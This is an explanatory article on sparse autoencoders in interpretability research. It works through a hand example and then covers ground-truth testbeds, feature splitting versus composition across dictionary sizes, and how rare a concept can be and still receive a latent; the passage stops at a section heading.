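# Feature splitting, rare features and unexplained error: what small interpretability testbeds leave out

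## What are small interpretability testbeds, and how does a sparse autoencoder work?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to work out what a trained neural network computes, and how, from the numbers inside it. Because training produces those numbers and nobody designs them, a researcher who claims to have found the part of a language model that represents French text, or a bug in a piece of code, has no specification to check the claim against. Researchers therefore often try a method first on a testbed, a small or synthetic system built with a known right answer (the ground truth). One method they test this way is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, which breaks a model's activity into a few pieces that researchers hope are meaningful. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies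 of SAEs in language processing alone.

### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design most current language models use, a layer usually has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a set of simple units called neurons. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream. At any of these points, the state of the computation for one token is a list of numbers called an activation. An activation of 512 numbers is a point in 512-dimensional space.

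Reading an activation neuron by neuron mostly fails, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore look for features, which are things the model itself represents, such as the fact that the text is in Korean. They work on the assumption that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. If two features are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, the activation is x₁ times the first direction plus x₂ times the second. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out this picture in detail, though it offers three working definitions of "feature" without committing to any of them.

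In 512 dimensions, only 512 directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but many more can be nearly perpendicular. In superposition, a network uses these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than it has dimensions. When one feature is active, any feature whose direction is not exactly perpendicular to it also appears slightly active, which is called interference. Interference stays low as long as features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, because few of them are then active at once.

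### The sparse autoencoder, with one example by hand

If an activation is a sum of a few directions out of a large stock, the task is to find the stock and, for each activation, the few. An SAE is a two-layer network that learns to do both at once:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Here x is an activation with D numbers. The encoder turns it into F numbers, and the ReLU function sets the negative ones to zero. Each of the F positions is a latent, one entry of the learned dictionary. Latent i has a strength on this input, fᵢ, and a fixed direction, the i-th column of the decoder matrix. The decoder multiplies each active latent's direction by its strength and adds the results to get x̂, the reconstructed activation. F is the dictionary size, or width, and is normally much larger than D. The average number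 of latents active on one input is called L0. The difference x − x̂ is the reconstruction error.

Training minimises a loss with two terms, averaged over a large sample of activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The squared error pushes towards a faithful copy, and the penalty pushes towards few active latents with small strengths. The experimenter chooses λ, which sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. Ideally the penalty would be on the number of active latents, but that number changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. The formula therefore uses the sum of the strengths (the L1 penalty) instead. It also assumes that each decoder column has length one. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the columns long. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024)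 let the lengths vary and prevented this by multiplying each fᵢ in the penalty by the length of its column. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest strengths on each input.

A sparse autoencoder with two-dimensional activations and three latents is small enough to work through on paper. Latent A points along (1, 0), B along (−0.6, 0.8) and C along (−0.6, −0.8), all with length one. The encoder and decoder both use these directions as their weights. Each latent has an encoder bias of −0.2, and the decoder has no bias. The activation to rebuild is x = (−1, 2).

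- A: (1)(−1) + (0)(2) − 0.2 = −1.2, which the ReLU sets to 0.
- B: (−0.6)(−1) + (0.8)(2) − 0.2 = 2.0.
- C: (−0.6)(−1) + (−0.8)(2) − 0.2 = −1.2, again 0.

Only B is active. The decoder returns 2.0 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (−1.2, 1.6), the error is (0.2, 0.4), and its squared length is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. With λ = 0.5, the loss is 0.20 + 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.20.

Adding 0.5 times A to 2.5 times B gives a perfect copy of (−1, 2). The error is then zero, but the strengths add up to 3.0 and the loss is 1.50, so at this λ the imperfect copy with one latent has the lower loss. At λ = 0.1 the pair has the lower loss, 0.30 against 0.40 for the single latent. The loss can't tell us which decomposition is right. If x came from feature B plus a little noise, the single latent is right and the pair includes a feature that wasn't there, but if a weak A was also present, the single latent leaves it out.

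The example also shows why the method needs sparsity. Recovering three strengths from two numbers has infinitely many solutions unless we require most of the strengths to be zero. Mathematicians call this problem compressed sensing, and solving it exactly is computationally intractable in general. Partly for that reason, Bricken and colleagues chose the SAE over more powerful algorithms. A stronger method might find features that the network itself cannot read, whereas an SAE is about as simple as the MLP layers that read features inside the model.

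### Systems with a known answer

On a real language model nobody knows how x came about, so researchers rely on indirect signs: low reconstruction error, low L0, and latents whose top examples look coherent to a reader. Bricken and colleagues reported that they spent a good deal of time looking for one easily measured number that would show whether their SAE was working, and found nothing satisfactory. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) point out in *Sparse Transformer* that without ground truth there is no way to tell whether a coherent-looking latent is a real unit of the computation or a product of the decomposition method. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat whether an SAE recovers the underlying structure as a separate question from whether its latents are interpretable or useful. The recovery question has a definite answer only where someone has specified the structure to recover, as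 is the case in several kinds of testbed.

**Toy models of superposition** are the smallest testbeds. Elhage and colleagues generated artificial inputs in which each number is one feature, zero with probability S and otherwise random between 0 and 1. A network with a single weight matrix W compresses these numbers into fewer dimensions, h = Wx, and then reconstructs them as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). The networks compress five features into two dimensions, 20 into five, or 80 into 20. When the features were dense, the two-dimensional network stored only the two most important. As the features became sparser, the networks started to store extra ones, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Each feature has its own column in W, so researchers can read from W which features the network has stored and where.

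**Synthetic activations** are made without a neural network. The builder chooses a set of directions, decides which features fire in each sample and how strongly, and adds them up. An SAE is then trained on the sums. Such experiments often have fewer than ten features, according to *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which itself uses 16,384. The builder knows both the true directions and the true firings, but a score can easily cover only one of them. The usual score is the cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular) between a true direction and the nearest decoder column. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) objects that this measures only geometry, while the encoder determines whether the latent ever fires. The geometric score can still reveal a bad setting. In a test with 128 features cited by Lamsiyah and colleagues, a TopK SAE recovered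 98.4% of them with 20 active latents per input and 23.4% with 50. These percentages can't be computed for a language model because its true features are unknown.

**Board-game models** come closer to language. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer only on lists of Othello moves and looked inside it for a representation of the board. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents on that model and on a chess model with the same architecture (eight layers, 512 dimensions). They tested the SAEs against a list of facts about the board, such as "there is a knight on f3", with 768 facts for chess (64 squares times 12 kinds of piece) and 128 for Othello. For each fact, they found the latent that best predicts it and scored the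 match from 0 to 1, then averaged the scores. The best SAE reached 0.48 on chess and 0.52 on Othello. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained directly on the labelled facts, reached 0.98 and 0.99.

So the activations contained the information, but no single latent matched most of it well. This is a less serious failure than it seems, because latents can fire on whole configurations of pieces. When Karvonen and colleagues combined all the high-precision latents to reconstruct the board, the scores rose to 0.85 and 0.95. The key is also incomplete, because researchers wrote it from what they know about the games, and the model may represent things that nobody thought to include. Othello also differs from language in sparsity. In a model with 128 dimensions, *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that L0 in the late MLPs came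 close to 128, which is far denser than in language models.

**Transformers with a built-in circuit** have a known mechanism. A circuit is the set of components that carries out a particular computation. Tracr compiles short programs directly into transformer weights, but the results don't resemble trained transformers because most weights are zero and no features are in superposition. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained the 86 small transformers in *InterpBench* to follow given circuits. During training, they ran a network on one input but replaced one component's activation with the activation it would have had on another input. They trained the network to change its output exactly as the program would if that component was in the intended circuit, and to keep its output unchanged otherwise. Most of the models have up to four attention heads per layer. One, which identifies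 which person in a sentence is the recipient, has six layers and 64 dimensions.

Earlier comparisons on circuits that people had traced by hand could not separate two automatic circuit-finding methods, ACDC and subnetwork probing, but ACDC was clearly better on InterpBench (p ≈ 0.0004). InterpBench's answer key has some weaknesses. In several models, setting a component to zero, a cruder test than swapping, showed effects from parts supposedly outside the circuit. Gupta and colleagues did not test SAEs because each model performs only one task, and they judged that it has too few features for the result to mean much.

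The Sparse Transformer of Korznikov and colleagues, from October 2026, falls between these toys and ordinary language models. It has five layers and 256 dimensions and was trained on simple children's stories. In each layer, only eight of 8,192 MLP neurons can fire at a time, so the MLP's output is a sum of eight known vectors, the kind of sum an SAE is meant to decompose. An SAE given the correct width and number of active latents found directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.465 to the true ones. A transcoder, a related network that predicts the MLP's output from its input, reached 0.709.

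Those neurons may not deserve to be called ground truth. Bricken and colleagues forced sparsity on a model, down to a single active neuron, and still got neurons that mixed unrelated things, because a neuron that covers two features vaguely can lower the prediction error more than one that covers a single feature precisely. Korznikov and colleagues checked their own model by having a language model describe each of 100 neurons and then use the description to predict when the neuron fires. Accuracy was 0.866, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary transformer with equal prediction loss and 0.5 for guessing. The vectors are known exactly by construction, but the evidence that each stands for one concept is empirical, and it is good but imperfect.

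### Small models without an answer key

A small model is not necessarily a testbed in this sense. The transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied in 2023 has one layer and 512 MLP neurons, and they called it "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand". They trained it on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text and did not place any features in it. They then trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion of its activations, and closely analysed one with 4,096 latents. They showed that many latents were readable and had sensible effects on the output, but they could not determine what share of the model's features they had found, because the total is unknown.

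The same holds for a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet, which was Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model of March 2024. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through the model, each with fewer than 300 latents active on an average token. Anthropic has not published the model's size.

For the toy models below, dividing the first column by the second gives the degree of superposition, which is 2.5 features per dimension in the smallest model and four in the other two. For the real models, the only available ratio is latents per dimension (from 1 to 256 in the one-layer transformer), which the experimenter chooses. This ratio affects how finely the latents divide up a concept, an effect known as feature splitting, but it does not measure how many features the model has.

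| System | True number of features | Dimensions of the activation | Dictionary size (latents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy models of superposition (2022) | 5, 20 or 80 | 2, 5 or 20 | none; no separate SAE |
| One-layer transformer (2023) | unknown | 512 | 512 to 131,072; main run 4,096 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet (2024) | unknown | not published | 1,048,576; 4,194,304; 33,554,432 |

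## Why does one feature turn into many as the dictionary grows?

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of several sizes on their one-layer transformer, and the larger ones divided text more finely. The smallest, with 512 latents, had a single latent for base64, a format that writes arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. That latent seemed to fire on every token of such a string. With 4,096 latents there were three base64 latents, and with 16,384 there were many more. This replacement of one general latent in a smaller dictionary with several specific latents in a larger one is called feature splitting.

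The three latents all cover base64, which at first looked like a fault, but each responds to a different pattern. One fires mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The digit latent does much less to raise the probability that another digit comes next, probably because the tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into a single token. The third fires on base64 strings that encode ASCII, meaning ordinary readable text. This wasn't obvious until the researchers noticed its strong response to the token ICAgICAg, which decodes to six spaces. They had not expected a model this small to separate kinds of base64.

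In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found one "San Francisco" latent in the 1M dictionary, two in the 4M dictionary and eleven in the 34M dictionary. The largest of these has 32 times as many latents as the smallest, which happens to be the ratio between 16,384 and 512 as well. (Most latents in the 34M dictionary were dead. Counting only live ones, the growth was about twelvefold.)

Splitting was already visible in a one-layer model, but scale changed what the latents represented. In the 34M dictionary, the latents near the one for the Golden Gate Bridge include ones for Alcatraz and the Presidio, which are places rather than character formats. The larger dictionaries also contained latents that had not split from a coarser one. For example, the 4M and 34M dictionaries had a group of latents about earthquakes, while the 1M dictionary had no related latent. Growing a dictionary therefore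 has at least two effects, splitting existing latents and adding new ones, and a count of latents does not distinguish between them.

### Merged features or combined features

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an idealised set of features, which dictionary learning would return if the dictionary were unlimited in size, and that many of these features form clusters with similar directions. A small dictionary has too few latents to give each feature its own, so it returns one latent that roughly covers the cluster. On this merging explanation, the fine latents are the real features and the coarse ones summarise them.

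The conjecture also accounts for the clusters. Any feature that fires on a full stop should predict a space and a capital letter next, whatever the surrounding text is about, and features with similar effects on the output should have similar directions. The conjecture explains some odd latents in the smaller dictionaries too, which fired on every instance of one token, such as the letter P at the start of a word. The model did not need its MLP to compute these, since the token alone carries the same information. Larger dictionaries had many P latents, each for a different context.

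The rival explanation is that the fine latents are combinations of simpler features, which the SAE learns because its training rewards sparsity. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, while a dictionary with nine can have one for each combination of colour and shape.

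Training with the loss from the previous section favors the nine-latent dictionary, even though the network has only six features. Suppose the features have perpendicular directions of length one, and the activation for a blue square is the blue direction plus the square direction. The six-latent dictionary reconstructs this activation with two latents at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. The nine-latent dictionary has a latent pointing along the sum, and its strength is the length of the sum, √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the nine-latent dictionary has the lower loss for every λ above zero.

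Clusters of similar latents are consistent with both explanations, because combinations produce them too. For example, "blue square" and "blue circle" share the blue direction and have a cosine similarity of 0.5. If small dictionaries merge true features, then splitting should stop once the dictionary is large enough, the finest latents should have no simpler parts, and each should descend from one coarse latent. If large dictionaries instead combine simple features, splitting can continue even after there are more latents than true features. The fine latents should then break down into a few parts that recur across the dictionary, some should descend from several coarse latents, and the amount of splitting should depend on how strongly training rewards sparsity.

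Bricken and colleagues' data hinted at the second pattern. When they traced three latents for technical writing from the 512-latent dictionary into the larger ones, they found that latents merged as well as split, so the result was more complicated than a tree. The coarse latent for "the" in mathematical prose raises the probability of "denominator" and "theorem", while a finer one for machine learning raises the probability of "dataset" and "classifier", so the finer latents correspond to real differences in what the model predicts. But a latent for "the" in machine learning text is also what a combination of two simpler features would look like, which fits the merging explanation.

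Some later papers use separate terms for these cases. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses "splitting" when a dictionary has "punctuation mark and comma" and "punctuation mark and question" but nothing for punctuation marks in general, and "composition" when it has "red triangle" in place of the independent features "red" and "triangle". Feature absorption is a third fault, in which the general latent remains but fails to activate on some of the inputs it should cover. The distinction between splitting and composition is clear in theory, but applying it to a trained dictionary requires knowing the true features.

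### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues tested the explanations on GPT-2 Small, a twelve-layer language model from 2019, by training eight SAEs on its eighth layer, with dictionary sizes from 768 to 98,304. Because an SAE's output is a sum over its active latents, they could add a latent from one SAE to another, a method they call SAE stitching. If adding a latent from a larger SAE lowers a smaller SAE's error, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had the information, and its output now includes it twice.

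Trying every combination would take too long, so they used cosine similarity as a shortcut for sorting latents. A latent from the larger SAE counts as novel if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE is below 0.7, and as a reconstruction latent otherwise. When the smaller SAE had 768 latents and the larger had 1,536, 657 of the larger SAE's latents were novel. One of these fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3. On text where it is active, the smaller SAE's squared error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rises from 2.23 to 2.52. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%.

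The other 879 latents overlap with what the smaller SAE already has, so adding them makes it worse, and they have to replace the similar latents instead. Leask and colleagues linked every pair of latents above the 0.7 threshold and swapped each connected group as a whole. A swap nearly always reduced the number of active latents. They moved step by step from the SAE with 768 latents to the one with 12,288 by adding the novel latents and then swapping the rest, and both kinds of step reduced the error on average. The same procedure worked between two SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B, a newer Google model, once they lowered the threshold to 0.4.

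The novel latents are good evidence that small dictionaries omit some information entirely, which neither explanation of splitting covers by itself. The reconstruction latents bear more directly on the dispute. Mostly they represent the same information with fewer latents active at once, and some of them resemble several latents in the smaller SAE. A blue-square latent should resemble two of the smaller SAE's latents, one for blue and one for square, whereas a true feature that had been part of one coarse latent should resemble only that latent.

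But the counts make the sorting look more precise than it is. A latent that combines two equal, perpendicular features has a cosine similarity of 0.707 to each, just above the threshold. One that combines three such features has a similarity of 0.577 to each and would count as novel, even though it contains nothing new. The "novel" group may therefore include some combinations, but it must also contain something else, because adding the whole group lowered the error.

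### Taking latents apart

A more direct test of the combination explanation is to try to decompose the fine latents. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the SAE with 49,152 latents, treating each latent's direction as if it were an activation. This meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and used about four of them to rebuild each direction.

The latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system decomposed into mobile phones, operating systems and, less predictably, Californian cities. To check whether such decompositions make sense in general, the researchers had the language model GPT-4o-mini read descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and pick the latent from five candidates. It was right for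 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The test was fairly easy because the four wrong candidates were random latents. The result shows that the meta-latents are related to the latent, but gives much less evidence about whether they fully account for it.

The shared parts don't seem to fully account for the decoder directions, since the meta-SAE explained only 55.47% of their variance. Some of the rest may be noise from training, but some may be specific to Einstein, and a defender of the merging explanation could fairly call that part a feature in its own right. The shared parts are also weaker evidence against the merging explanation than they look, because Bricken and colleagues had argued that distinct features with similar effects would have overlapping directions.

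The merging explanation accounts less well for where the parts come from. The meta-latents closely resemble the latents of ordinary SAEs of similar size trained on GPT-2 Small itself. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with its nearest match from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE became only slightly less accurate. So, to a large extent, one can write the directions in a big dictionary as sums of directions from a small one.

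If composition is a product of training, it should be possible to train against it. In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) trained an SAE on layer 20 of GPT-2 Large together with a small meta-SAE, and penalised the main SAE whenever the meta-SAE could easily rebuild its decoder directions. The average size of φ, the correlation between whether one latent fires and whether another does, was 7.5% lower than in an otherwise identical SAE, so most of the correlation remained. Accuracy was only slightly worse, with prediction loss rising by 3.1% when the SAE's output replaced the model's activations, compared with 2.5% for the ordinary SAE. Levinson also reports that latents for tokens with several meanings split into one latent per meaning, so a penalty meant to remove composition also produced some finer latents.

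### Is there a right dictionary size?

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks into smaller ones. They argue from the two experiments that SAEs do not find such a set, since small dictionaries lack information that latents in larger ones add, while many latents in large dictionaries decompose. No intermediate size avoids both problems, because the same increase in size that adds novel latents also adds recombined ones. They conclude that no single size gives the right units, and that researchers should try several and choose by task. Their probing results fit this advice. When they tested how well a single latent predicts a labelled property of a text, such as its language or the sentiment of a review, the effect of dictionary size varied by dataset.

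The conclusion is about SAEs, and Leask and colleagues leave open whether canonical units exist. They studied two language models, and none of their dictionaries was close in size to those for Claude 3 Sonnet.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) supports them with a theoretical argument based on the training loss alone, with no assumption about how the data arose. If a datapoint activates two latents, and latents are plentiful, a third latent pointing straight at the datapoint can replace them. Its strength is the length of their sum, which is never more than the two separate strengths added together, so the penalty falls or stays the same and the reconstruction is just as good. The coloured shapes above are one case of this. Repeating the replacement gives an optimal dictionary with one latent for every datapoint (or for every group of datapoints lying in the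 same direction from the decoder's bias). Splitting under this loss therefore stops when the remaining error on every datapoint is smaller than a limit set by λ, not when the dictionary reaches the number of true features.

Dorrell also shows that an optimal dictionary cannot keep a general latent together with a specific one that fires only when the general one does. For example, a "dog" latent and a "labrador" latent are unstable together unless they point the same way. Training has to turn them into latents that never fire together, which splitting does. Dorrell tested about 3,700 frequently active latents from an SAE on GPT-2 Small. On the type of text used in training, none of the roughly 14 million pairs violated the condition, but some did when he fed the SAE French, German or computer code.

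The absence of a general base64 latent from the larger dictionaries is not evidence that the model lacks a general representation of base64, because the loss would have removed such a latent whether or not the model had that representation. A wider dictionary can also lower the loss without recovering more features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the extreme example of a data distribution on which 1,000 latents chosen at random have a lower combined error and penalty than the best possible dictionary of two.

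Some evidence from a testbed suggests that the L1 penalty can be set so that the number of features stops growing. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) used networks with 64 hidden neurons, trained on three parity tasks. In each task, the network reports whether four bits contain an odd number of ones. The tasks limit how many meaningful features there can be. As the dictionary grew from 32 to 1,024 latents (half to sixteen times the size of the hidden layer), the number of features found levelled off when the penalty was 0.1 or more. At 0.01 it kept rising throughout, and at 10 the SAE suppressed the features entirely. It is harder to tell whether a usable middle range exists in a language model, and how anyone would recognise it without a known limit on the number of features.

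### The case for stable features

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, October 2026) is the strongest reply to Leask and colleagues. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg assume that activations are sparse sums of a fixed set of features, called atoms. They prove that, under certain conditions, a dictionary too small for all the atoms will recover the most common ones, provided that training allows the right number of active latents. As the dictionary grows, it should keep those atoms and add rarer ones. On this view, splitting is a temporary effect of the dictionary being too small.

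Their model of how this happens uses a general feature, "pet", and two specific ones, "dog" and "cat". If the dictionary has only one latent for these features, that latent learns mostly the pet direction, with a little dog and cat mixed in, and fires on all pets. With two latents, the dictionary learns pet-plus-dog and pet-plus-cat, and no latent fires on pets in general. With three, it can learn pet, dog and cat separately. The general latent should therefore disappear at medium dictionary sizes and return at larger ones. Peng and colleagues call the mixed latents molecules.

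They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on llama-embed-nemotron-8b and Google's gemini-embedding-2, two embedding models that turn a whole text into one vector. In the 4,096-latent dictionaries, 72.6% of the directions for gemini-embedding-2 and 69.4% for llama-embed-nemotron-8b had a match in all five larger dictionaries. They also trained dictionaries of equal size on different collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of the directions matched across collections, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation.

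To test the prediction about lost general features, they needed labels at more than one level, and one of their sets uses the first letters of words. The table gives results from the Gemini model for the latent that best represents the letter "a". Each of the last four columns shows how often that latent fires on inputs that begin with a particular pair of letters.

| Dictionary size | Active latents allowed | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
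|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 latents, separate molecules had come to cover most of the family. One of them, a mixture of 0.85 "ab" and 0.36 "a", detected 87% of the "ab" inputs. At 131,072 latents, the general latent was back, alongside specific latents for the two-letter openings. The limit on active latents also changes down the table. When Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest one, the dip in the middle disappeared. Splitting here seems to have come mainly from too tight a limit on active latents, and only secondarily from dictionary size.

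They read the San Francisco latents in Claude 3 Sonnet the same way. On this account, the Alcatraz and Presidio latents have similar directions because each contains a shared direction for the area, and the penalty in those SAEs was too high for that direction to have its own latent. This is a prediction about Sonnet, and the supporting measurement comes from the Gemini embeddings, where the median cosine similarity between latents for different openings under "a" fell from 0.144 in the 32K dictionary to 0.008 in the 131K dictionary.

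The figure of about 70% is weaker evidence for canonical units than it seems, because the matching threshold is again 0.7. A "blue" latent in a small dictionary would match a "blue square" latent in a larger one, with a similarity of 0.707, even though the general latent had split. Peng and colleagues' second measure, the correlation between the latents' activity across texts, mostly avoids this problem. If all nine coloured shapes are equally common, "blue" and "blue square" have a correlation of only 0.5 and would not match. By that measure, 59.7% and 66.4% of the latents persisted. So a large minority of latents do not survive every increase in size, but a majority do, which would be unexpected if latents kept splitting endlessly.

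Other weaknesses are harder to fix with the existing data. The analysis of molecules uses the latents of the largest dictionary as stand-ins for atoms, and there is no larger dictionary to test whether those latents would split too. If the frequency of features falls with the square of their rank, the theorem guarantees recovery of only on the order of the square root of the dictionary size, or about 360 features out of 131,072, though the SAEs recovered far more in simulations. No one ran these tests on the residual stream of a model that generates text, where each token has its own activation. Peng and colleagues call that the natural next step.

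They also seem to contradict Dorrell directly. He finds that general and specific latents cannot coexist in an optimal dictionary, but they extracted 114,762 parent-child pairs from a single SAE, among them "Food", "Potatoes" and "Hash browns / rosti". The two results most likely differ because they concern different training objectives. Dorrell's loss penalizes every unit of activation strength, so replacing two latents with one combined latent always lowers the loss. A TopK SAE has no such penalty as long as it stays within its limit on active latents, and combining latents helps only when that limit is too tight. If that is right, the endless splitting in Dorrell's theory follows from the L1 penalty, which the SAEs for both the one-layer transformer and Claude 3 Sonnet used.

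Looser sparsity does not always help. It brought back the lost "a" latent in the embedding models, but in the parity networks too weak a penalty caused the spurious growth. The embedding experiment measured whether a general latent survived, and the parity experiment measured the total number of features found, so a setting that is good for one may be bad for the other. Nobody yet knows which setting is right for a language model, so Leask and colleagues' practical advice stands for now. But the reply by Peng and colleagues weakens the inference from "latents change with dictionary size" to "there are no stable features to find".

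### Answer keys with a single level of detail

A testbed's builder has to decide what counts as one feature, and the coloured shapes show how much an SAE's scores depend on that decision. Suppose the key lists three colours and three shapes, but the SAE has learned the nine combinations. For each true direction, the nearest latent has a cosine similarity of 0.71. The blue-square latent fires only on blue things but catches only a third of them, so its F1 score for detecting blue (a combined measure of precision and coverage, from 0 to 1) is 0.5. Now suppose the key lists the nine combinations and the SAE has learned the six simple features. The scores are again 0.71 and 0.5, so the builder could not tell from them whether the SAE had divided the features too finely or too coarsely. Reconstruction error would not help either, because it would be zero in both cases.

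The choice of dictionary size can also hide the problem. If the experimenter gives the SAE exactly as many latents as the key has features, as Korznikov and colleagues did, the SAE has no spare latents to represent combinations in addition to all the simple features. A high score in this case is evidence that the SAE can find the listed features when the experimenter has already chosen the level of detail.

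A low score also needs careful interpretation. It could result from a mismatch between the key's level of detail and the dictionary's, which may explain why groups of latents recovered the chess and Othello boards so much better than single latents did. The key may also be wrong about the network. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that a dictionary can differ from the list of features that generated the data and still describe the model correctly. A network trained on coloured shapes might come to represent blue squares as a unit, perhaps because they have a special role in the task. An SAE with a latent for blue squares would then score lower, even though that latent matched the network.

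A more informative testbed would have an answer key with several levels, with separate entries for "blue", "square" and "blue square". It would score every level across a range of dictionary sizes and sparsity settings. The word-opening labels that Peng and colleagues used already have several levels. If they had covered only two-letter openings, the dictionary of 2,048 latents would have looked simply better than the one with 512, and the loss of the letter "a" would have gone unrecorded.

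## How rare can a concept be and still be found?

When a latent splits, other latents still cover its subject, but some subjects have no latent at all, such as earthquakes in the 1M dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. To see how common such gaps are, Templeton and colleagues took categories of things the model has learned about and checked which members had a latent.

Scaling Monosemanticity tested for a concept by giving the model a short text that named it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recording which latents were active on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet then explained what each of the five strongest latents fires on. A person read the explanations and judged whether any of them identified the concept as the most important part. For Feynman, "mid-20th century physicists" would not have counted, but "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would have, just barely.

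When asked, Sonnet could list all 32 London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. But Templeton and colleagues found latents in the 34M dictionary for only about 60% of the boroughs, or roughly 19. They took this as a sign that the model has many more features than they had extracted.

The 60% could be too low, because the search covered only five latents on one token and would miss a borough latent that ranked sixth there. It could also be too high, because a latent can pass the test and still fire mostly on other things. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a reader's notes on the study, objects to the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature" because most of the text that activates the latent has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues report that its weaker activations include other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. In this study, then, a concept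 "has a latent" if some latent fires strongly on it and the explanation mentions it specifically.

### One over the number of alive latents

Templeton and colleagues ran a larger test on chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. They chose concepts that a single unambiguous word can express, some common and others very rare. To estimate each concept's frequency, they searched text similar to the SAE's training data for its name with a space on either side. This count is rough (for the element lead, it includes the verb), but elements that appeared often in the text almost always had a latent, while those that appeared rarely did not.

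In all four categories, larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts. Templeton and colleagues found that a concept became more than 50% likely to have its own latent at a frequency consistently slightly below one divided by the dictionary's number of alive latents. The shares of dead latents below are theirs, and the other figures are calculated.

| Dictionary | Dead latents | Alive latents | One over the alive number | Chance that a latent firing at this rate looks dead |
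|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million tokens | under 0.01% |
| 4M | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens | about 3% |
| 34M | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million tokens | about 43% |

The last column matters because Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens. If firings are independent, a latent that fires on average once in 12 million tokens has a chance of about e^(−10/12), or 43%, of not firing in that sample. Real firings cluster, because a document that mentions a place once tends to mention it again, and this raises that chance. But latents also fire on related text, so a latent for a rare concept probably fires more often than the concept's name appears.

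Some of the 22 million "dead" latents in the largest dictionary may therefore be working latents for very rare things. If so, the true number of alive latents is higher than 12 million, and the threshold is not as far below one over that number as it seems. Miscounting live latents as dead can't explain the same small gap in the 1M dictionary, because almost no latent near the threshold there would look dead.

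When Templeton and colleagues rescaled the frequencies by the number of alive latents, the curves for the three dictionaries roughly overlapped. From this they extrapolated that a dictionary would need about a billion alive latents to include one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. The sample used to identify dead latents would also have to be larger. A latent that fires once in a billion tokens would look dead in about 99% of 10-million-token samples, and a sample would need about 3 billion tokens to have a 95% chance of including at least one firing.

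The extrapolation goes far beyond the data. The three dictionaries come from one layer of one model, and their alive counts differ by a factor of about 11, while a billion is 80 times the largest count. The concepts were also all things with one-word names. An abstract concept such as deception can appear in a text that never uses the word, so a word search cannot measure its frequency, and nobody knows whether the same threshold applies to it.

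### Why frequency decides

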